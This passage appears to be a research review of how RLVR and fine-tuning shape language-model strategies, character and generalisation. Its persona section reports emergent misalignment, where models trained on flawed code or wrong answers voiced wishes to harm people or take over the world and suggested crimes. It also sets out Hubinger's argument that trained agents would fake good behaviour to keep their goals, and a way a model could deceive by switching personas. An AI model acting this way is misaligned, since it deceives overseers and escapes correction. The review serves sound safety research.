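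After training on mathematics alone, both Qwen and Gemma solved more BoxNet puzzles at least once in 1,024 attempts. In these planning puzzles, the model directs coloured boxes to their targets. Qwen solved 51 of 100 puzzles, up from 34, and its single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Gemma solved 30, up from 16, although its single-attempt success fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one puzzle, which required moving a blue box to a neighbouring square before its final delivery, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. Those successes were about three quarters of all the correct answers it gained on newly solved puzzles.

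Qwen's coverage of AIME 2024 fell from 27 of 30 questions to 25, while its coverage of AIME 2025 rose from 23 to 25. These shifts are fragile, since three of the four questions had only one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. But some losses were large. Cheng and colleagues also ran a variant of the experiment that added 5,000 programming problems to the training. One test question asked for a sum over every pair in a list of up to 100,000 numbers, which a program can compute quickly by sorting the list first. The base model answered it correctly in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but the trained model never did because every program it wrote was too slow.

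### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model that divides an attempt into two stages. The model first chooses a strategy *z* for a problem *x*, then produces an answer *y* by following it:

P(*z*, *y* | *x*) = P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

A strategy is valid for a problem if it can lead to a correct answer. RLVR makes valid strategies more likely on the training problems, and this change spreads to other problems according to how similarly the model represents them and the training problems. Cheng and colleagues write this similarity as an overlap, *c*. A strategy's support on a new problem is the sum of *c* between that problem and each training problem for which the strategy is valid.

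Their main theorem describes where long training leads. On a new problem, the trained model uses only the strategies with the highest support, and it keeps the base model's relative preferences among them. Let *S* be that set of strategies, *M* the set that is valid for the new problem, and P₀ the base model's probabilities. The trained model's chance of choosing a valid strategy is then

P₀(*S* and *M*) / P₀(*S*)

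Suppose that on a hard problem the base model derives the answer with probability 0.5, tests small cases with probability 0.2 and guesses from a pattern with probability 0.3. Deriving and testing small cases are both valid, so the model uses a valid strategy with probability 0.7. Developers then train it on easy problems that all overlap equally with the hard one. The effect of this training depends on which strategies work on the easy problems.

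| Strategies with the highest support | Chance of a valid strategy on the hard problem |
|---|---|
| Deriving and guessing equally | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625 |
| Deriving alone, because guessing sometimes fails | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 |
| Guessing alone | 0 / 0.3 = 0 |

In the first case, the model becomes worse at the hard problem even though training rewarded a good strategy, because it keeps guessing and loses the habit of testing small cases, which had less support. In the second case, very few failures are enough to eliminate a habit. If deriving is valid for all of 1,000 easy problems and guessing is valid for 999 of them, the theorem implies that training eliminates guessing completely.

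These sharp outcomes occur in the limit of endless training with almost no penalty for departing from the base model, and the changes before that limit are gradual. Suppose there is one training problem, with an overlap of ½, and training has so far made deriving four times as likely on it relative to each of the other strategies. On the hard problem, deriving becomes 4^½ = 2 times as likely relative to the others. The weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 become 1.0, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.13 and 0.20 after dividing by their total. The chance of a valid strategy therefore rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

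If a habit such as persistence counts as a strategy, this theory differs testably from the view of Yudkowsky and Soares. They expect a system trained on varied hard problems to become driven in general. Under the theorem, persistence spreads to a new task only through overlap with training problems where it helped. With no overlap, the model's choice of strategy doesn't change. However, Cheng and colleagues studied methods of solution, so their data don't show whether persistence follows the same rule.

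The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The model must choose from the same fixed list of strategies for every problem, and it must be able to learn to answer every training problem correctly by any valid strategy. The features by which it represents problems must never change, and those of different training problems must not overlap, although the proof extends to a somewhat weaker condition. Fixed features may be a fair approximation for many models, since *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that the features of RLVR-trained models often drift very little from those of the base model.

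The fixed list matters more to the dispute because it rules out new strategies from the start. The theorem shows that selection alone could produce gains like those on BoxNet, but not that it did. The theorem is also consistent with transfer in either direction, depending on the overlaps assumed. A harder test would be to measure the overlaps before training Gemma and use them to predict which of its scores would fall.

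### Whether training also adds strategies

In some of Cheng and colleagues' own results, training appears to have added strategies. Of the trained Qwen model's 3,840 answers, 487, or 12.7%, used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. One question asked where one pattern of letters appears close to another. The base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 of its answers, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16.

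Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model never uses a strategy. A strategy it uses 2% of the time has about a 72% chance (0.98¹⁶) of not appearing in any of the 16, and one it uses 17% of the time still has about a 5% chance. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would have contained some strategies missing from the first, so the 12.7% is an upper limit on what training added in this sample, and the true figure could be far lower.

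Better evidence comes from problems that the base model almost never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game and new puzzles, so that the pretraining text could not have contained any solutions. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights made 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems and solved none of them.

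Ordinary RLVR failed here, as expected when every attempt in a group gets the same reward of zero. So Sun and colleagues began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They found that on easier problems, or with less careful training, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened skills the model already had.

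Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further by controlling everything the model saw. They pretrained a small network on an artificial language where, for example, "dff" can be shortened to "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model had to find shortcuts. The pretrained network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

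Because the researchers knew every rule of the language, they could check each step. The trained network had learned to combine several steps into one valid step. For instance, it could turn "bae" directly into "a", while the original rules required two steps, first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". These combined steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and became more common than single steps around iteration 12,500. The researchers found similar results when training a Qwen model to simplify logic circuits. The model also applied one shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, and did so correctly on seven of nine circuits.

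Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as new. Before reinforcement learning, the network had the single steps but not, in any practical sense, the complete shortcuts, and the token limit kept it from solving the harder problems. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of shortening steps in pretraining the same but made them follow one another less often, reinforcement learning no longer produced the shortcuts in the same way. This fits a weaker form of the selection view, in which pretraining supplies the parts and reinforcement learning can assemble them as well as choose among finished strategies.

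A little outside help can also extend what a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then tried a three-round procedure. In each round, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's reasoning for about 20 of them, and resumed the reinforcement learning. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. This result is compatible with the selection view because the new reasoning came from a teacher, but it shows that a few examples may be enough to take a model beyond what it could originally solve.

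New strategies that a model learns in training don't necessarily transfer to other tasks. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model which had learned to derive answers went back to ineffective enumeration on unfamiliar tasks.

Training length probably explains some of the disagreement. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early gain came from better formatting, but 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient grading that ignored formatting. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* found that hard problems raise overall scores only modestly but do the most to widen the range of problems a model can solve, and that longer training gradually lets a model move away from its original features. Gandhi and colleagues stopped after 250 steps, and Cheng and colleagues counted strategies after 200.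 Steps differ in size between studies, but a network like the one that learned to shorten strings would have shown no sign of its new strategies that early.

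## The view that training shapes a general character

On the selection view, RLVR changes how often a model uses the methods it already knows. Other researchers apply a similar idea to whole characters. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and machines, and later training influences which of them it acts as. Because a character's traits come as a set, rewarding one may also bring out others. A model that learned to cheat on small tasks might become dishonest in general, and one that learned to admit uncertainty about medicine might become more honest about code.

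### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the interest in this view began with an accidental discovery in 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but its answers to unrelated questions also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind.

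A follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), notes that the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented insecure code as educational. In the educational version, the model still learned to write flawed code, so the flaws alone can't explain the wider change. It seems to have mattered that the model gave flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

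Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in eight other fields, including mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on either right or wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each field. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the right answers did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

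They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. In the earlier fine-tuning, a model instructed to answer incorrectly had written the example answers, and their wording might have carried hints of malice. The reinforcement learning result rules out that explanation, because a reward is a single number and any malice must have come from o3-mini itself. In its chain of thought, o3-mini sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character.

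### From one answer to a whole character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out a mechanism. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and they expect training to make the assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of this account, training works like Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

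P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | request, character)

Suppose a model has three characters available, and training rewards it for slipping a security flaw into a program. With invented numbers, the weights change like this:

| Character | Starting weight | Chance of adding the flaw | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 97% | 1% | 41% | 1% |
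| Careless | 2% | 30% | 25% | 22% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 34% | 77% |

Real training moves far more slowly, but in the same direction. If the user asks for insecure code to show to a class, all three characters will probably provide it, so their weights barely change. Inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that a shortcut is permitted, relies on the same reasoning.

The account also applies to surprising results that have nothing to do with morality. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, as a writer in the 1880s might.

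Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to look for features in GPT-4o that became more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, the most influential one responds mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

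The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on just over a hundred examples of secure code almost eliminated it, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. This quick recovery is easier to explain if the earlier training strengthened a character the model already had than if it built a new one.

Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version is too strong. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between an easy probability question and a plan to poison a city's water. It wrote "heads", which meant the probability question, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. So training changed the model's predictions even when it was not speaking as the assistant. A choice of character for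 the assistant would not fully explain that change.

### Rewarding good traits

If bad traits spread this way, good ones should too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) listed fifteen traits they wanted a model to have, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that called for these traits, along with criteria for grading the replies. The conversations covered twelve fields, including medicine, law and mathematics. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 working robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. A reply scores higher if it proposes a small, reversible change rather than an update to the whole fleet.

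The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One was trained on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning problems, and the other on the same mix with 5% replaced by the trait conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the trait data, with a mean improvement of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

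Rewarding the traits improved scores on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten scores improved significantly, so the gains came from the reward rather than from the conversations alone.

More frequent refusals account for part of the gain. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. When the researchers counted only prompts that both models answered, scores still improved on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 evaluations tested traits that the training had directly rewarded. Scores on the other 13 improved by only about 0.06 on average, and five of those, including tests of scheming and of deception in the chain of thought, changed by less than 0.02.

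A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The mean improvement on these evaluations was 3.6 points, so the effect extends to ordinary use but seems smaller there.

A stricter experiment used only health conversations for the 5%, then tested the model on other subjects. The model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, with a mean improvement of 11.3 points. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. But on a general misalignment test based on Betley and colleagues' work, its score rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

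The health conversations rewarded conduct such as withdrawing a medical claim that the model couldn't support, so a later improvement in honesty about code shows the same virtue carrying over to a new field. It is weaker evidence that training one virtue also produces different ones, which would be the counterpart of training on bad car advice leading a model to suggest bank robbery.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to steer both models with opening instructions to play a particular character. These are the average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations:

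| Character in the instructions | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives forbidden mental-health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The trait-trained model resisted the harmful characters much better, while the helpful character improved both models by about the same amount. After the researchers fine-tuned the trait-trained model on bad medical advice, its score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for another model. But that model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning on the standard mix might have given the same protection.

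### One character or several

If a single character shaped all this conduct, a model that did well on one alignment test should do well on most others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and found a mean correlation between pairs of tests of only 0.107, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Even two tests of reward hacking were not strongly correlated.

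They also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. It explained 28.2% of the variance. With so few models, unrelated scores would produce a figure of roughly 15% to 21% by chance. The test scores therefore share some variation, but this component leaves most of it unexplained.

These weak correlations are compatible with the training results. A single training method can improve many kinds of conduct, even when models that do well on one kind are only slightly more likely to do well on another. Similarly, regular exercise can improve a person's heart, bones and mood, even if people with healthy hearts are not reliably more cheerful.

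Wang and colleagues also found that several characters were involved. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature produced factual errors. Models trained on different sets of wrong answers misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature matched any of these patterns.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a general evil persona is the wrong explanation. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples, tested them on 822 prompts, and measured how far each prompt lay from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the models' replies became less malicious as this distance increased, with a mean correlation of −0.73. The researchers averaged scores over groups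 of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer of the network with the strongest correlation, so the correlation probably overstates how predictable a single reply is.

For comparison, they told four of the original models to be evil. Malice then had almost no relation to distance on average (−0.08), though the figure for individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. Changing only the format of the harmful training examples, for instance from advice to code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The study used only fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may have different effects.

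This is good evidence against a complete switch from one character to another. The pattern resembles the one in Cheng and colleagues' theory of strategies, in which a habit spreads more to new problems the more they overlap with the training problems. But the toxic persona feature still had a causal effect on replies about many subjects. "Character" is therefore best understood as several linked tendencies, each stronger in situations that resemble the training.

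### What plain mathematics should do

On the persona account, ordinary mathematics training should have little moral effect. A kind mathematician and a cruel one are about equally likely to solve an equation correctly, so rewarding the solution does not change their relative weights. The training should favour careful and persistent characters over careless ones, along with any other traits that usually accompany care and persistence in the pretraining text. Rewarding bluffing should favour bluffers over honest solvers, because bluffers are more likely to guess confidently. Training can reward bluffing, since the flawed attempts with correct answers that Ding and colleagues found earn the full reward.

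Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, describe this selection mathematically. In their simplified model, RLVR multiplies the weight of each style of answering by

1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ

where μ is the chance that the style leads to a correct answer, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If β is 0.5, a style that succeeds 90% of the time gains about three times as much weight as one that succeeds 20% of the time. The formula contains nothing about whether the style is pleasant or honest.

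After a model was trained on school mathematics, its score for staying in character on a role-playing test fell from 3.19 to 3.06. This drop suggests that mathematics training slightly reduces a model's range of characters, but it doesn't show which traits the remaining characters have.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested conduct more directly in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They gave five sets of harmful requests to Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on mathematics or code, and found that the models remained as safe as before or became safer. They also proved that training leaves the safety of a model's answers unchanged if safety and success are statistically independent. But the proof considers each prompt separately, so it leaves out how training on one task can affect another. The experiments are better evidence, though they measured replies to harmful requests, not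 honesty or persistence.

### When training might override the character

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay written for colleagues at Anthropic, argues that a persona will explain a model's behaviour only up to a point. Hubinger thinks that a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning draws out a character the base model already had, and that this still largely described models in November 2025.

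Companies have strong reasons to train models on longer tasks that affect the world, such as running a business. Gathering resources and influence helps a model succeed at these tasks, and success requires it to pursue long-term goals consistently. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would create a coherent agent with such goals instead of drawing out an existing character. Most such agents would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed their goals. Rewarding good results would then no longer correct those goals.

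In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20% to 25%, compared with 10% to 15% for accidentally selecting a bad persona. The argument reaches much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky and Soares's, but it depends on the kind and amount of training, so plain mathematics training should do far less to create such an agent.

Hubinger also expects training to select different characters as models become more capable. A weak model can only imitate a superintelligent AI badly, so the imitation earns little reward. A stronger model may imitate one well enough for training to favour that character, and if the character is misaligned, it may also be better at hiding its misalignment.

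Marks and colleagues are unsure how long their account will hold. It is supported by the fact that adapting an existing character is an easy way for a network to meet its training objective. But programs have learned to play chess and Go by reinforcement learning from random starting weights, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without an existing character. Developers greatly expanded later-stage training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that the account predicted behaviour as well as before, though they hadn't measured this.

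They also describe how a model could deceive people without having a dishonest character. Suppose developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might act as someone who lies about them, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 when the subject comes up. That character would answer honestly, but the model would still deceive people by switching to it.

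If models misbehave mostly because of characters they learned in pretraining, they should have familiar motives such as ambition or resentment. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds that most of the bad incidents so far involve recognisable goals or shifts between personas. But he thinks it quite plausible that a full understanding of current models would reveal motives that are strange to us.

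## Do skills carry from easy problems to harder and longer ones?

The three views disagree about what models learn in training, but on each view, that learning matters for harder work only if it carries over. The simplest test is a problem of the same kind that is more difficult or takes more steps. Results from 2024 suggested that models handle such problems well, but later results have been less encouraging.

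### School examples and college questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave Llama-2-70b, a base model from Meta, ten science and mathematics questions with their answers, followed by a new college-level question. High-school examples helped it as much as college examples did. To compare results across tests, they calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

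(Easy − None) / (Hard − None)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If a model scores 40% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 56% with easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the benefit of the hard ones. Across four sets of questions and six human measures of difficulty, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. It fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples provided 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples 57%.

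Ten examples can't teach a model college physics, and examples in a prompt don't change its weights, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. Hase and colleagues also thought the easy examples had drawn out existing knowledge, and they did not conclude that models had learned entirely new skills.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained solvers and graders on competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then tested them on levels 1 to 5. A grader scores the steps of a proposed solution. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and weighted a vote on the answer by the grader's scores. This beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on the hard problems. They concluded that graders carry over to harder problems better than solvers do, which could help people supervise work they can't check themselves.

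They also trained a 7-billion-parameter solver on only the easy problems, using what is essentially reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where only correct final answers are rewarded. Its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 42.0% on easy test problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.1% on hard ones, where it solved about five more problems than before.

In another of their comparisons, a solver fine-tuned on worked solutions from all five levels got 13.7% of the hard problems right, and one fine-tuned only on the easy levels got 14.9%. The easy levels alone worked about as well as all five, but that can make easy data look better than it is, because both solvers still failed on more than five in six hard problems.

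Kordi and colleagues, who based their difficulty scores on the results of thousands of models, found much weaker transfer. They divided each of six test sets into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the others. The gains were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, models trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups but much worse on the middle and harder ones. Training on hard groups didn't reliably help with easy questions either. The pattern was broadly the same in seven models from two families.

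### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define difficulty. Human ratings have little to do with which questions models fail, so a set of high-school questions includes some that models usually get wrong, and a set of college questions includes some that they usually get right. A model trained on the high-school set has therefore practised on a wide range of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues removed this overlap by sorting questions by how often models failed them. They also used ten groups instead of the two or three in earlier studies, which let them test much wider gaps in difficulty. The drop from 74% to 57% that Hase and colleagues found with third-grade examples is consistent with their results.

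The studies also measure success differently. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training. If neither easy nor hard examples help much, easy ones will look fine by the first measure even though they barely improve the model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any group.

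Kordi and colleagues' models may also have had less knowledge that they weren't already using. Their developers had already fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Llama-2-70b was a base model, which may fail a question simply because it doesn't treat the question as a request for the right answer. If easy examples mostly help a model use what it knows, they should help instruction-tuned models less. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

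Neither study used reinforcement learning, and neither shows whether long practice on easy problems teaches a skill. Hase and colleagues used at most a few hundred examples, and a tenth of ARC is only 117 questions.

### A good method that disappeared on harder problems

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), Ziqi Pang and Yu-Xiong Wang tested RLVR on a task that let them observe the model's method as well as its answers. The model receives an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find several inputs that produce that output. For example, a function might replace each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, with the last digit compared to the first. If the output is 22, the two input digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct. Pang and Wang call working backward from the output in this way derivation.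 The alternative is enumeration, where the model guesses complete inputs and checks them one by one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, for 200 steps on 18 functions. Each problem asked for two inputs and gave an output of four to six digits. On six new functions of the same type, the model reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation 85% of the time. They then made the problems harder in four ways:

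- asking for three to six inputs
- giving outputs of six to ten digits
- making both of these changes together
- using functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length, which never happened in training

The model's accuracy stayed above 80% when it only had to find more inputs. On the other three sets, it used derivation less than half the time and otherwise guessed. Most of its failures were loops of guesses that continued until it ran out of tokens. Its accuracy was 6% on the functions that changed the length of the string.

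The model had not learned to cheat. It had learned to derive answers on problems like those in its training, as one would expect from Cheng and colleagues' theorem, in which a strategy spreads only between problems that overlap. The researchers could predict which method the model would choose from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning, which suggests that it chose out of habit rather than from its analysis of the function.

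Pang and Wang largely restored derivation by mixing in an equal number of problems with exactly one correct input. These problems were not clearly harder, and they looked less like the test, which always asked for several inputs. On the functions that changed length, derivation rose from 48% to 92% and accuracy from 6% to 25%. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 5.3% without the one-answer problems and 21.7% with them. Adding more functions with several answers didn't help, so greater variety doesn't explain the improvement.

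Their explanation is that guessing succeeds less often when a problem has only one correct answer. There are a million strings of six digits. If 100 of them are correct, a random guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries, but if only one is correct, once in a million. The success rate of derivation falls much less, because each step rules out many possibilities at once.

They also worked out how a reward for the final answer can favour a good method. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, given what the model has written so far. Averaged over many attempts, training credits each token with the change it makes to *p*. A step that raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a credit of 0.3, and one that leaves *p* unchanged gets none. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same weight, but with large groups of attempts its average effect points in the same direction. Useful steps therefore become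 more likely relative to useless ones, even though nobody grades individual steps. If this theory is right, other ways of making guesses less productive should also encourage derivation. Pang and Wang tried a shorter limit on reasoning and extra restrictions on the digits, and both increased derivation.

But the repaired model got only 25% accuracy on the problems with changed lengths, even though it used derivation on 92% of them. When one-answer problems made up three quarters of the training, derivation became more common still, but accuracy fell below that of the even mixture. The researchers inspected 128 problems on which models trained with different mixtures disagreed. The model with the most one-answer practice made execution errors, such as faulty arithmetic, on 32.8% of them, compared with 24.2% for the even mixture. A habit can therefore carry over to problems where the model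 lacks the skill to apply it reliably, and accuracy scores alone won't show this.

The same split appeared in ordinary mathematics. One AIME problem is to find the number bases *b* above 9 in which 17 divides 97, which means that *b* + 7 must divide 56. The model trained on both types of problem went through all the divisors of 56 and found both answers, 21 and 49. The model trained only on problems with several answers set up the condition differently, dropped most of the cases and found only 49. But it completed a long polynomial division that the other model failed to complete.

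Pang and Wang chose a model that suited their experiment. A Llama model reached only 27.1% on the familiar problems after training, so its failures on harder ones would have been weak evidence about strategy, while a newer Qwen model reached 97.8% after just 20 steps. Because the model was selected this way, the results show that a good method can disappear on harder problems, but not how often this happens.

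### Three ways for mathematics to be new

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of mathematics, with problems that a program generates at controlled levels of complexity. It distinguishes three kinds of generalisation.

| Kind | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles in an eight-sided figure | Count them in a twelve-sided figure |
| Compositional | Find common divisors of integers and, separately, roots of polynomials | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
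| Transformative | Solve an equation by testing likely roots | Solve one that needs an unfamiliar substitution |

In each experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems. Exploratory generalisation was the most successful. Training on the two lowest levels of a logic puzzle raised accuracy on those levels from 30% to 91%, and the model reached 83% on higher ones. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 percentage points on the training levels but only 8 on harder problems. In finding the greatest common divisor of two integers, accuracy at the highest of five levels stayed at 3%, whether training covered levels 1 and 2 or levels 1 to 4. The low level of the training problems therefore can't be the only obstacle in that task.

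Training on two skills separately usually added less than 6 points on problems that needed both, even though accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%. Closely related skills combined better, with gains of 7.5 to 15 points. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, the small network that learned to merge steps was rewarded for solving problems that required merging. The training on separate skills never rewarded combining them, which may explain much of the difference.

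On transformative problems, the trained model often scored 0%. Training could also reduce accuracy. Before training, the model solved 70% of a set of unusual problems about the rank of a matrix. Training on conventional matrix-rank problems raised accuracy on the conventional problems by 56 points but lowered it on the unusual ones by 30 points, apparently because the model had replaced a method that worked better with the familiar one.

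These were short training runs on a small model, so they don't establish a limit on what larger models can do. But they show that an improvement on easy problems can come with a large gain, no gain or a loss on harder ones, depending on whether the same method still works.

### How small errors limit long tasks

A longer task may need no new method at all, only the same steps repeated more reliably. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then finishes a task of *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task it finishes half the time:

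*t* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

For tasks it finishes 80% of the time, 0.8 replaces 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

If a model that gets 99% of steps right learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, and it can finish tasks about ten times as long. It needs no new knowledge to do this. This calculation is probably the best reason to expect that a habit learned on short problems could have large effects on long ones.

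However, the habit has to be accurate. If the model also spoils one correct step in 200 by "correcting" it, its accuracy per step is only 99.4%, and the length falls from 693 steps to about 116. Sun, Hu and colleagues found that re-checking sometimes led DeepSeek-R1 to abandon a correct line of reasoning.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and tested its assumption that accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as they received the words one at a time. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, with 32 billion weights, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 steps.

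Accuracy fell partly because errors led to more errors. The researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at the hundredth step. The more wrong answers they inserted, the lower the accuracy, even in larger models. Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which their developers had trained with reinforcement learning, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

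This looks like a habit that protects long tasks, but it differs from the error-catching habit in the calculation. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers at all, so they ignored old mistakes instead of fixing them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task successfully instead of continuing the pattern in its context. But these models also run without their reasoning from earlier turns, which may make them less dependent on what came before. Removing the earlier history helped ordinary models too, so training may not explain the whole benefit.

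Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could complete in one go. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, that would be roughly one mistake per 10,000 steps.

Sinha and colleagues tested finished models, so they didn't measure how practice on short tasks affects long ones. Pang and Wang measured this on a small scale by training a model on outputs of four to six digits and testing it on outputs of six to ten. Their model often switched to a worse method as the outputs grew longer. The formula assumes that a model keeps working in the same way, but a change of method can make a long task fail well before small errors would.

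### Time horizons and undisclosed training

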